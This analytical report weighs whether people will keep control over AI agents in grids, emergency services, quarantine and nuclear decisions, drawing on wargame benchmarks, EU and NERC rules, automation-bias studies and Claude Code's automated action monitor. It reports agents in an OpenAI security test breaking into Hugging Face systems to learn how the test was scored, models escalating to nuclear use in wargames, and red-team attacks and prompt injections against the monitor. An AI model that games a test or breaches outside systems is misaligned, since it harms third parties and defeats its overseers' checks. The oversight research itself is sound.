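When models answered the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts (72% for Gemini and 25% for DeepSeek). This is a strict standard, since a model that gave its usual answer 84% of the time would produce five identical answers on about 42% of prompts. More worryingly, on 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

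It might seem that nobody can call these answers wrong, because there is no answer key. But disagreement puts a minimum on the error rate. If a prompt has one best answer and a model's five runs split four to one, at least one of the five must be wrong, whichever option is best. At least four runs agreed on 67% of escalation prompts. Since all five agreed on 43%, exactly four agreed on 24%, and no more than three agreed on the remaining 33%. The share of wrong answers is therefore at least

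0.24 × 1/5 + 0.33 × 2/5 ≈ 0.18.

So at least 18% of the answers were not the best one, and the true figure could be much higher, because five identical answers can all be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often.

The calculation assumes that each crisis has a single best option. If two options are equally good, switching between them is harmless. Some strategists have also argued that unpredictability can deter an opponent, but that argument applies to a leader who is unpredictable on purpose, not to one who unknowingly receives advice that changes by chance.

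A more practical objection is that the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1, a setting that makes word choice quite random. A lower temperature would make the answers more consistent, but not better, and small changes to the question could still change them. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

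Human experts may be inconsistent too, but the benchmark has no human answers, so we don't know how often experts would change their answers if they saw the same scenario five times. Instability is a reason to distrust a single answer from a model, but it doesn't prove that a human adviser would be more consistent. An organisation that used a model for advice could run each question several times and show officials how the answers varied.

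### Do games and multiple-choice answers predict conduct in a crisis?

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers in the benchmark, but it used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's games with a deadline.

Part of the difference comes from counting answers in one study and games in the other. An average game had about 31 separate choices, since two sides played nearly 16 turns. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one in a game would be

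1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47.

That is close to half of all games, but well below the 20 out of 21 in which it happened. The gap must come from other differences, such as the deadlines, the opponent's moves and the territory a side could gain by escalating. A model's tendency to recommend nuclear use therefore doesn't carry over unchanged from one test to the next, let alone to a real crisis.

Neither format closely resembles how an official would probably use AI. A staff member is more likely to ask for a summary of intelligence reports or a list of options than to ask a model to answer a multiple-choice question. The benchmark leaves out some of the most natural responses to a crisis, including asking for more information, consulting allies and sending a private message to the other side. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19% of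 the time. Across all the areas they tested, most of the alternatives the models suggested were close to one of the listed options, often with conditions added.

The artificial format let the researchers change one thing at a time and show that the name of the country alone was enough to change the advice. An open-ended conversation would be more realistic but much harder to score. Such tests are much better at revealing weaknesses than at showing that a model is reliable. If a model's advice changes with an irrelevant detail in a simple test, its users need a good reason to think that this won't happen in a complicated crisis.

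Wargames with human players have some of the same problems, since the players know that nobody will die, but they allow a direct comparison between models and people. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. As Payne summarises it, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to changes in how the scenario was framed. Their advice also took little account of differences between opponents. The game had no nuclear options, and the models are now several generations old, so the results are historical and don't measure current AI. Nobody has yet given the benchmark's scenarios to experts.

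Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and most nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of those decisions. The simulations are therefore more relevant to AI that gives advice than to AI that acts. If leaders keep formal control, the prediction will be right about nuclear confrontations, but this will be only weak evidence for it. Whether leaders also have effective control depends on how well they can question the AI's advice.

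### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors what was happening. He told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

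Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He also said he had been far from certain.

His reasoning can be put into numbers, though they are invented. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 1,000, the system would detect 95% of attacks, and it gave a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. The chance that an alarm was real would then be

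(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.49,

or about even. Now suppose that only 1 real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, while nearly all false alarms would show only a few. The chance that the alarm was real falls to about 2%. But if the chance of an attack that night had been 1 in 10, the same calculation would give about 68%. No test of the satellites could have told Petrov which starting figure to use.

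Petrov's case, which people often cite as proof that a human must stay in control of nuclear weapons, shows that a person can correct a machine's mistake. It can't show how often people do so, since he became famous because he was right. He also had no authority to launch missiles, and if he had passed on the warning, his superiors might have rejected it themselves. Much of the story rests on his own account.

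Five years later, in July 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They would have done better to believe the machine, unlike the person in the earlier case, who was right to distrust it.

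The Soviet system could detect flashes but had no information about how a nuclear war might start. A modern language model is trained on a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy and might raise the same objection Petrov did, that an attack with five missiles makes little sense. Giving it Petrov's situation would be a poor test, because the story is famous and almost certainly in its training data. Researchers would have to invent false alarms that aren't in any model's training data, and mix them with scenarios in which the attack is real so that a model couldn't do well by dismissing every warning.

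Petrov's control was effective because he could check the alarm against the radar, his doubts about the satellites and his idea of what a real attack would look like. An official who receives the intelligence, the summary and the recommendation from the same AI system has much less independent information to check them against, even if nothing can happen without that official's approval.

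## Rules, commitments and surveys on who must decide

Engineers' field reports rarely mention accountability, but laws, licences and government pledges routinely address it. Most of them name a person or body accountable for what happens. Far fewer require a person to approve each consequential action beforehand, so they support the prediction less than their wording suggests.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

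The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some AI for power grids and emergency dispatch. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the Act's rule on human oversight, as amended to July 2026. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them while they run. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it "in a safe state". Developers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine.

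None of this amounts to close human control. Article 14 requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must verify the match separately, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control. A grid company could apparently let an agent disconnect districts without approval and still comply, as long as someone competent could follow what it was doing and stop it.

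Specialists disagree about whether the EU AI Act lets high-risk systems run without routine human oversight. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (SAPEA, 2025), a review by Europe's science academies, claims that Article 14 explicitly prohibits this. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) concludes that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. The second reading seems right, because Article 14 contains no explicit ban and only requires oversight that is "appropriate and proportionate". But a company would still break the law if it ran an agent that nobody could monitor.

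Requiring a stop button may cause more trouble than any rule requiring human approval. An agent that halts halfway through restarting a grid could leave several small networks running with nobody ready to balance them, and an agent managing an epidemic has no safe state to return to. Developers may have to give such agents a narrower job to meet the requirement.

### Which emergency tools the EU rules cover

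The duties apply only to systems that count as high-risk. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission issued draft guidelines on how to decide which systems qualify. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that they aren't binding but will probably become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act. These examples are from the Commission's *Essential Services* and *Critical Infrastructure*.

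| What the tool does | High-risk? | The Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition, while the call-taker decides | Yes | It helps to classify the call |
| Transcribes unclear emergency calls and picks out keywords | No | It doesn't evaluate or classify the call |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and recommends where to send crews | Yes | It influences where responders go |
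| Detects anomalies on the grid to support decisions on load distribution or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Warns the grid control centre of a coming outage | No | It is only one of several precautions, and the operator decides what to do |
| Forecasts imbalances on the grid every 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to harm |

The draft treats most advice about dispatch as high-risk but leaves out much of the advice that grid operators would use. The fourth tool in the table is high-risk, yet the Commission exempts another that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check. The two descriptions overlap, so a company might struggle to tell which one applies to its tool.

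The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. The Commission correctly points out that a false warning doesn't create an outage, but a missed warning is more dangerous if operators have come to rely on the tool and stopped looking for trouble themselves.

An agent that could disconnect districts by itself would be much harder to exempt. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the draft, a company can't avoid high-risk status by keeping a person involved or by splitting the work among several agents, which the authorities would assess as a single system.

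None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The prediction runs until the end of 2031, so they could affect it for about four years. The Act exempts AI that governments use for military or national-security purposes, so the duties have no bearing on a nuclear confrontation. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention quarantine orders either.

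### Certified grid operators

In the United States and much of Canada, a mandatory reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) requires grid companies to staff their real-time control desks with people who hold a NERC certificate. Operators must pass an exam to get the certificate and keep up their training to retain it. NERC defines a system operator as an individual, so an AI agent can't take over the post.

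However, the staffing rule doesn't require the certified operator to approve every action. Automatic load shedding is an accepted exception, and software already adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to balance supply and demand. The rule itself wouldn't stop a certified operator from supervising an agent that switched lines on its own. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations treats AI as support for operators, but it isn't binding.

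Who is accountable is also less clear than it seems. The standard concerns operators, but the company pays the fines for breaking it, which can exceed a million dollars a day in the United States. An operator might insist on approving each action to protect their career, while the company might prefer whichever arrangement causes fewer blackouts.

### Quarantine orders

Public-health law comes closer to requiring approval of the specific action. US federal rules require a quarantine order to be in writing, explain the facts behind it, and be signed by the CDC's director or an authorised representative. The agency must reassess the order within 72 hours. An AI agent could draft and recommend the order, but a person would have to sign it. State governments hold most quarantine powers, and their procedures vary.

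A signature proves only formal control, since an official could sign hundreds of drafts in an afternoon. The reassessment helps much more if a different person does it with fresh information than if the same agent writes the second report.

Officials sometimes override their advisers. WHO's director-general alone can declare a public health emergency of international concern, after hearing from a committee of experts. In July 2022 the mpox committee split nine to six against a declaration, and he declared an emergency anyway. He had several days and could hear the experts argue with each other, whereas an official who receives one recommendation from one AI system hears no such debate.

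### Pledges on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made statements of this kind, in differing forms. These are political commitments, not treaties, and outsiders can't inspect the command systems to check whether states honor them.

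The US–China statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a leader who had five minutes to accept or reject an AI system's recommendation would comply with it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France went further, committing to human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Letting an AI system filter which radar reports reach the president would arguably break that commitment.

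In December 2024, the United States enacted a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The policy is more formal than a summit statement, but a later Congress could repeal it. It also does not specify how much AI may shape the information used to make that decision.

These pledges make it very likely that leaders will keep formal control of nuclear weapons until the end of 2031. But they are weak evidence about the four conditions, because a state whose leaders drilled with AI every week would still have good reasons to make them. No leader wants to lose the power to decide, or to make an enemy think that a computer might start a war.

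### Ambulance crews in Himeji

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. The researchers asked the staff to imagine a near future in which self-driving vehicles were common and an ambulance could drive without anyone on board needing to touch the wheel or pedals. The staff rated this ambulance twice, once for ordinary driving and once for emergency driving.

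They trusted it less in emergencies, were less willing to ride in it, thought it would do less for safety, and felt more anxious. In written comments, ten of them mentioned the complexity of emergency driving, such as other drivers' unpredictable behaviour, and nine doubted whether the system could do the job.

Their views on responsibility hardly changed. When asked who would be most responsible for a crash, 30 of the 34 (88.2%) named the same party in both conditions, and 26 of those 30 also gave it exactly the same share of the blame.

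| Most responsible for a crash | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| The crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| The driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| The crew's organisation | 5 | 6 |

Respondents trusted automated driving less with the siren on, but responsibility was the same in both conditions, so a change in responsibility can't explain the drop. This weakens the idea that accountability drives resistance to autonomy. Their comments suggest they doubted the machine could handle the driving. Accountability could still lower trust equally in both conditions, and one respondent refused to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash.

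The stability may also be partly due to the questionnaire, because the question about ordinary driving always came first and a busy respondent could repeat the answer. The 34 respondents all came from one station. Even if they had been a random sample of all fire staff, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 73% to 97%. Only one of them had ever ridden in a highly automated vehicle, so their answers show what they expect to feel. Experience may change that, as the two operators in the Australian robot trial had a higher opinion of the autonomous system after they had watched it work.

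### Robots that inform, and robots that decide

The 22 emergency workers in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* were more welcoming, and most had positive attitudes towards robots. The questions were about semantic information, such as a label that identifies an object as a gas tank and gives its distance. On average, the workers wanted this information to be accurate 74.6% of the time to trust it and 67.8% of the time to find it useful.

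Many responders prefer teleoperation because they want to look around, and a tool that is wrong a quarter of the time can still help them do that. Nobody would accept the same error rate from an agent that cut off power to hospitals. The thresholds therefore apply to gathering information, and the researchers don't report asking who should make decisions. They also recruited the workers through their own contacts, which probably favoured people who already liked robots.

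In one answer that bears on accountability, the workers listed high responsibility and fear of error among the causes of fatigue and mental overload during missions. Someone afraid of making a mistake might be reluctant to give up control, or might be glad to let a machine decide, and the survey doesn't show which is true of these workers.

### What crisis-management experts recommend

SAPEA's working group names several areas where responders shouldn't rely on AI: decisions that trade one group's interests against another's, situations that depend on local knowledge, crises with no precedent in the training data, and work that depends on human relationships. Ordering a quarantine in a new pandemic could fall into all four.

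This recommendation is more a considered judgement than a finding. The group states at the outset that AI must support people and not replace their judgement, and it had less than six months for a rapid review. It reports that there appears to be no evidence yet on how much human control is adequate for different uses in crisis management. The recommendation may be right, but nobody has compared outcomes with more and less human control.

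Sharma and Pursiainen match the type of oversight to the task. They would let software stabilise a grid automatically when people are too slow to act, but require approval before it restores service or reconfigures the network. For a large crisis they propose "human-in-command". Despite the strict-sounding name, people would set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI would operate within them. An organisation would refute the prediction if it adopted this arrangement where the four conditions held and let the AI take consequential actions that nobody had approved.

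Unclear rules may also keep people in control for now. According to SAPEA, emergency services might hesitate to use AI for real-time decisions without clear standards because they fear the consequences of a failure. If so, clearer liability rules could lead an organisation to relax human control, even if it still drilled rarely and the law still held someone responsible. Seeing whether this happens would help test how much the fear of blame matters.

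### Blame without control

In Himeji, the largest group held the crew responsible for an ambulance that the crew didn't drive. Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when automated systems fail, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had little control. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

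One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over when the instruments were unreliable.

A later crash shows that the nearest person can be at fault and still take more than a fair share of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving and had done too little to keep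 drivers attentive.

People don't always blame the operator. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite a study by Zhai and colleagues in which people assigned less responsibility to humans as automation increased, partly because they thought the humans had less control. In another study, participants blamed manufacturers and government more for an autonomous car's crash than for a human driver's.

Where Elish is right, accountability gives organisations a reason to prefer formal control to effective control. Having an official approve an agent's actions gives the organisation someone to blame, even if the official can't judge those actions. The approval step would then protect the organisation more than the public.

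### Why the approver gets worse as the agent gets better

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about factories and control rooms. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the parts they couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Watching a machine and taking over from it are both difficult for a person who does little else. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a beginner again. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Even motivated people struggle to stay alert for more than about half an hour while watching a machine when almost nothing happens. If a company has a computer make decisions because it takes more into account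 than a person can, nobody can check each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

An experiment on visual search suggests how large the effect could be. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

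Suppose approvers missed an agent's errors at the same rates. If 10% of the agent's proposals were wrong, 1.6% of all proposals would be wrong and still approved (10% × 16%). If developers cut the agent's error rate to 1%, that share would fall to 0.3% (1% × 30%). The agent would make a tenth as many errors, but the number that reached the public would fall only to about a fifth. These figures are only illustrative, because checking a switching plan is different from spotting a hammer in a picture. The better agent is still clearly safer overall, but the approver adds less to its safety than before.

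### Accepting bad advice in a hurry

Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, tested how people reacted in what seemed to be a real emergency. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, but for half of them it made a detour into the wrong room first. Then the corridor filled with artificial smoke and an alarm went off. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit, although participants could have left the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make a mistake.

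In a small follow-up, the robot directed six people towards a dark room whose entrance was mostly blocked by furniture. Two obeyed, two waited beside the robot, and two left by the door they knew. The participants may have assumed that researchers wouldn't put them in danger, and they weren't trained responders. Even so, a fire crew can't count on evacuees to reject bad directions from a machine.

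Experts do better but are still susceptible to automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology specialists to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their overall performance, but in 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

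The specialists could compare the advice with their own first estimates, but an approver in an emergency may see the agent's proposal before forming any opinion. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an opinion essay on military command, warns that AI can narrow the options before anyone reviews them. An official who chooses carefully among three plans still has no control over which plans the agent left out.

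### Can design and drills restore judgement?

Interface designers can make people think before they accept AI advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 people AI advice on replacing ingredients in meals. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice, or ask to see it. This group accepted wrong advice less often than those who got it at once with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, which might tempt an agency to switch them off.

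SAPEA likewise doubts that explanations are enough, because people become overconfident when they don't know whether a model suits the situation. It recommends showing how uncertain an output is, indicating when not to use the tool, and agreeing in advance how to overrule it. Annett and Giordano propose compulsory human checkpoints, with a log of each decision, when a conflict reaches set thresholds, but these checkpoints give people time to judge only if the organisation is willing to wait.

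Bainbridge thought that operators should regularly work by hand or train on simulators. She also noted the irony that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because operators so rarely have to step in. Reactor crews at US nuclear plants, for example, commonly spend about one week in every five or six in training, much of it on a full-scale simulator. Few health ministries could release their senior officials for that long, and simulators cannot prepare people for a fault that nobody has imagined.

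Agencies can at least plant faulty proposals in drills to measure whether approval works. Airports already test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and recording whether the screener reports them. Screeners also get practice at finding weapons because they see them more often. If an approver caught all of 30 planted errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share missed would be about 9.5%. At three planted errors per monthly drill, reaching 30 would take ten months.

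The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones, including those based on false data that the approver also sees. The drills would also have to be stressful. SAPEA found that crisis organisations don't consistently include a human approval step or test it under stress. Sharma and Pursiainen say stress and information overload degrade human judgement even without AI. A fair test would therefore have officials handle some of the same drills without the agent, to see whether they made fewer mistakes.

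## General-purpose agents in everyday use and what could change the pattern

Software engineers were the first to use general-purpose AI agents on a large scale, and their work is nearly the opposite of disaster response. According to an Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. An engineer can try a change on a copy of the program, run thousands of automatic tests in minutes, and restore the old version if something breaks. Someone is still accountable for the result, but a faulty web page rarely causes deaths. If the four conditions explain why people keep close control in emergencies, engineers should give their agents much more freedom.

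### How far control has loosened in software work

Most of the figures come from AI companies measuring their own products and staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its own programs in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's own work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

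Staff estimates are no more reliable. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it has found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by its research staff. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities and decided whether to release a model.

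Experienced engineers have moved from approving each step of an agent's work to something like directed autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a period when Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

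In August 2026 Anthropic made this looser arrangement the default for most individual and small-team customers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Unless these users switch close human control back on, a program now decides whether to allow most actions that could do serious damage.

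### What the human approvals were worth

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that asking users for approval had caught very little. Users approved 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The automated check reviewed the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other two numbers in this table are calculated from those.

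| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the same commands were often hard for both.

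The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These numbers may not apply directly to a control room. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. An operator about to reconnect a city has more reason to look. Every planted command was also dangerous, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the experiment doesn't show how often the real check blocks safe commands.

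Software work fits the prediction, since people loosened control where the conditions were weak. But Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems customers use. An engineer making such a change may have the same agent and the same daily practice as on any other task, so the only difference is the harm an error could do, which is not one of the four conditions.

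### Everyday use

The simplest way for general-purpose AI to avoid the pattern seen in rescue robotics is everyday use, which lets an agency use an agent often and become familiar with it without waiting for a disaster. The best evidence is the steady growth of autonomy in Claude Code, where the longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to more than 45. The increase was smooth, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump with each release. Anthropic suggests that one reason is growing trust among heavy users.

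This doesn't show that familiarity with one task makes people trust an agent with another. In Anthropic's wider sample of about a million actions, nearly half were in software, and only 0.8% of the whole sample looked irreversible. People who stay for 750 sessions also probably liked the agent from the start.

Still, some everyday work resembles emergency work. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of jobs on its computers. An engineer gave Claude access to the system with little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally take two or three days. A power company has small failures of this kind every week. The wider sample included a cluster of actions for responding to fire emergencies, though Anthropic couldn't tell whether they were real or simulated.

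Familiarity may also loosen control in an undesirable order. People first stop reading the approval requests, which ends effective control, and then someone measures how little the approvals achieve and removes them. An emergency agency that ran Anthropic's experiment on its own staff might also conclude that approvals achieve little, even if its agent was much less reliable than Claude Code.

### Broad training in place of disaster records

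A model for sorting damaged buildings needs thousands of labelled photographs from past disasters. A general-purpose model is trained on engineering manuals, accident reports and medical textbooks, so it may be able to reason about a situation that no disaster dataset contains. The crashed upgrade is a small example, since nobody had trained Claude on that particular fault.

Anthropic chose to publish that example because it went well. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on its most open-ended software tasks, as judged by another Claude model. In that example, Claude could also test one setting at a time on the running jobs and see what happened, but an agent can't try different quarantine rules on a city until it finds one that works.

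Written records also leave out much of what people know in a disaster. An inquiry may explain why a power station failed to start but omit the noise that made an experienced engineer suspicious. The equipment in a factory or on a grid also changes. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025, warns that a model of an industrial process can drift from the real process over time.

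Broad training can still reduce the amount of testing needed, if it gives assessors good reason to expect the agent to do well. The agent would need to do well on unfamiliar emergency scenarios written after its training ended, because the amount of training material alone isn't reason enough.

### Cheap drills in simulated emergencies

Rehearsals are scarce partly because they are expensive, but an agent can rehearse overnight on a thousand computers. Security testing shows how such drills can improve a system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some that had got past its automated check. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new check caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one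 caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an agent will obey them. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. With the automated check switched on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models.

If the 720 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. The bound rises to 2.3% if runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, and to about 4% if the correlation is 1. This is a good result for one kind of attack, but even this many drills do not rule out failures that would matter on a power grid.

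An agent may also learn to do well in drills rather than in real emergencies. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored. Drill designers can make this kind of cheating harder by hiding the scoring program, changing the scenarios and checking how the agent reached its result.

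As in the power-grid competitions, drills that only the agent takes part in would also leave its human colleagues out of practice.

### Attacks that move faster than approval

A cyberattack on infrastructure could leave people no time to approve the defence. Attackers who use AI can work at the speed of software, and they have many vulnerabilities to exploit. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious ones in important software within a few weeks, and that defenders now have more trouble fixing vulnerabilities than finding them. A company with thousands of vulnerabilities will be tempted to let an agent fix them.

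The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it is for people to review what large numbers of agents do. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, one person would take 194 hours to read them. Anthropic has already given up on having people review this much activity. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time in August, and that a monitoring program checked every action before it happened. The program blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 session records a week, and about 50 of those were sent to people.

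Only part of a cyberattack has to be fast. In December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had spent months inside the power companies' networks before opening circuit breakers remotely while the operators watched. Crews restored power within hours by going to substations and closing the breakers by hand. An agent might have helped most during those months, when people would have had time to check its warnings.

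Shutting a system down to protect it can also cause an emergency. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's business computers in May 2021, the company shut down its fuel pipeline as a precaution. The pipeline stayed shut for about five days, and filling stations across the south-eastern United States ran out of fuel. An agent with authority to isolate a control system could do similar damage in response to a false alarm.

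A utility could therefore authorise a few limited responses in advance, such as blocking a stolen password or closing one remote connection, and require approval for anything that would interrupt supply. Under the prediction's definition, the limited responses aren't consequential as long as staff can quickly undo them. The prediction would fail if a utility also let the agent disconnect equipment that customers depended on. Of the five routes, this one is the most likely to make the prediction fail, because training can't make a person approve an action in two seconds.

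### Adoption in haste

Institutions that keep AI out in normal times may use it most carelessly in a crisis. Vaintrob (2025) makes this argument about the US government in *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Pressure to automate builds up while an agency delays, and when a crisis comes, the agency skimps on testing and security. By then the available systems are more capable and more dangerous to deploy without preparation, and the agency has few experts who can question a supplier's claims.

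Her evidence that agencies were delaying is fairly good for early 2025. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones, and the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. Her claim about what happens next is a forecast, and no past case of an agency rushing to adopt advanced agents supports it. The nearest example is the hospital score that spread during COVID-19 before anyone had validated it, but that score only advised clinicians.

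The gap may also be closing. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that adoption had accelerated. A handful of large agencies still accounted for most of it, however, so a small agency with a rare emergency task could be as unprepared as before.

Adopting early has its own dangers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The AI Adoption Gap* wanted more discussion of them, starting with government dependence on AI. Vaintrob accepts that steady adoption could make officials less alert to the risks. She recommends preparing for rushed adoption even if nobody wants it, with AI experts on standby, tools already tested, and staff who can take over if the automation fails. She also wants safeguards to be light, because agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis, just when they need them.

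This route is the most troubling for the prediction, because control would loosen even though rehearsal, testing and experience were all as poor as the four conditions require. It also separates the forecast from the recommendation, since an agency might abandon human approval in a panic, which would not be evidence that approval had become unnecessary.

### Half the time and four times out of five

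METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. In late 2025, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of about 4 hours and 49 minutes with a 50% success rate, but only 27-minute tasks with an 80% success rate.

The gap follows from the curve METR fits to its results. If *h* is the task length at 50% success, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

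1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR's two figures give a β of about 0.58. The same curve then gives about two minutes for 95% success and seven seconds for 99%. METR's tasks can't confirm the last two figures, because a few faulty tasks would be enough to distort them, but they show how little a 50% result implies about an agent that must hardly ever fail.

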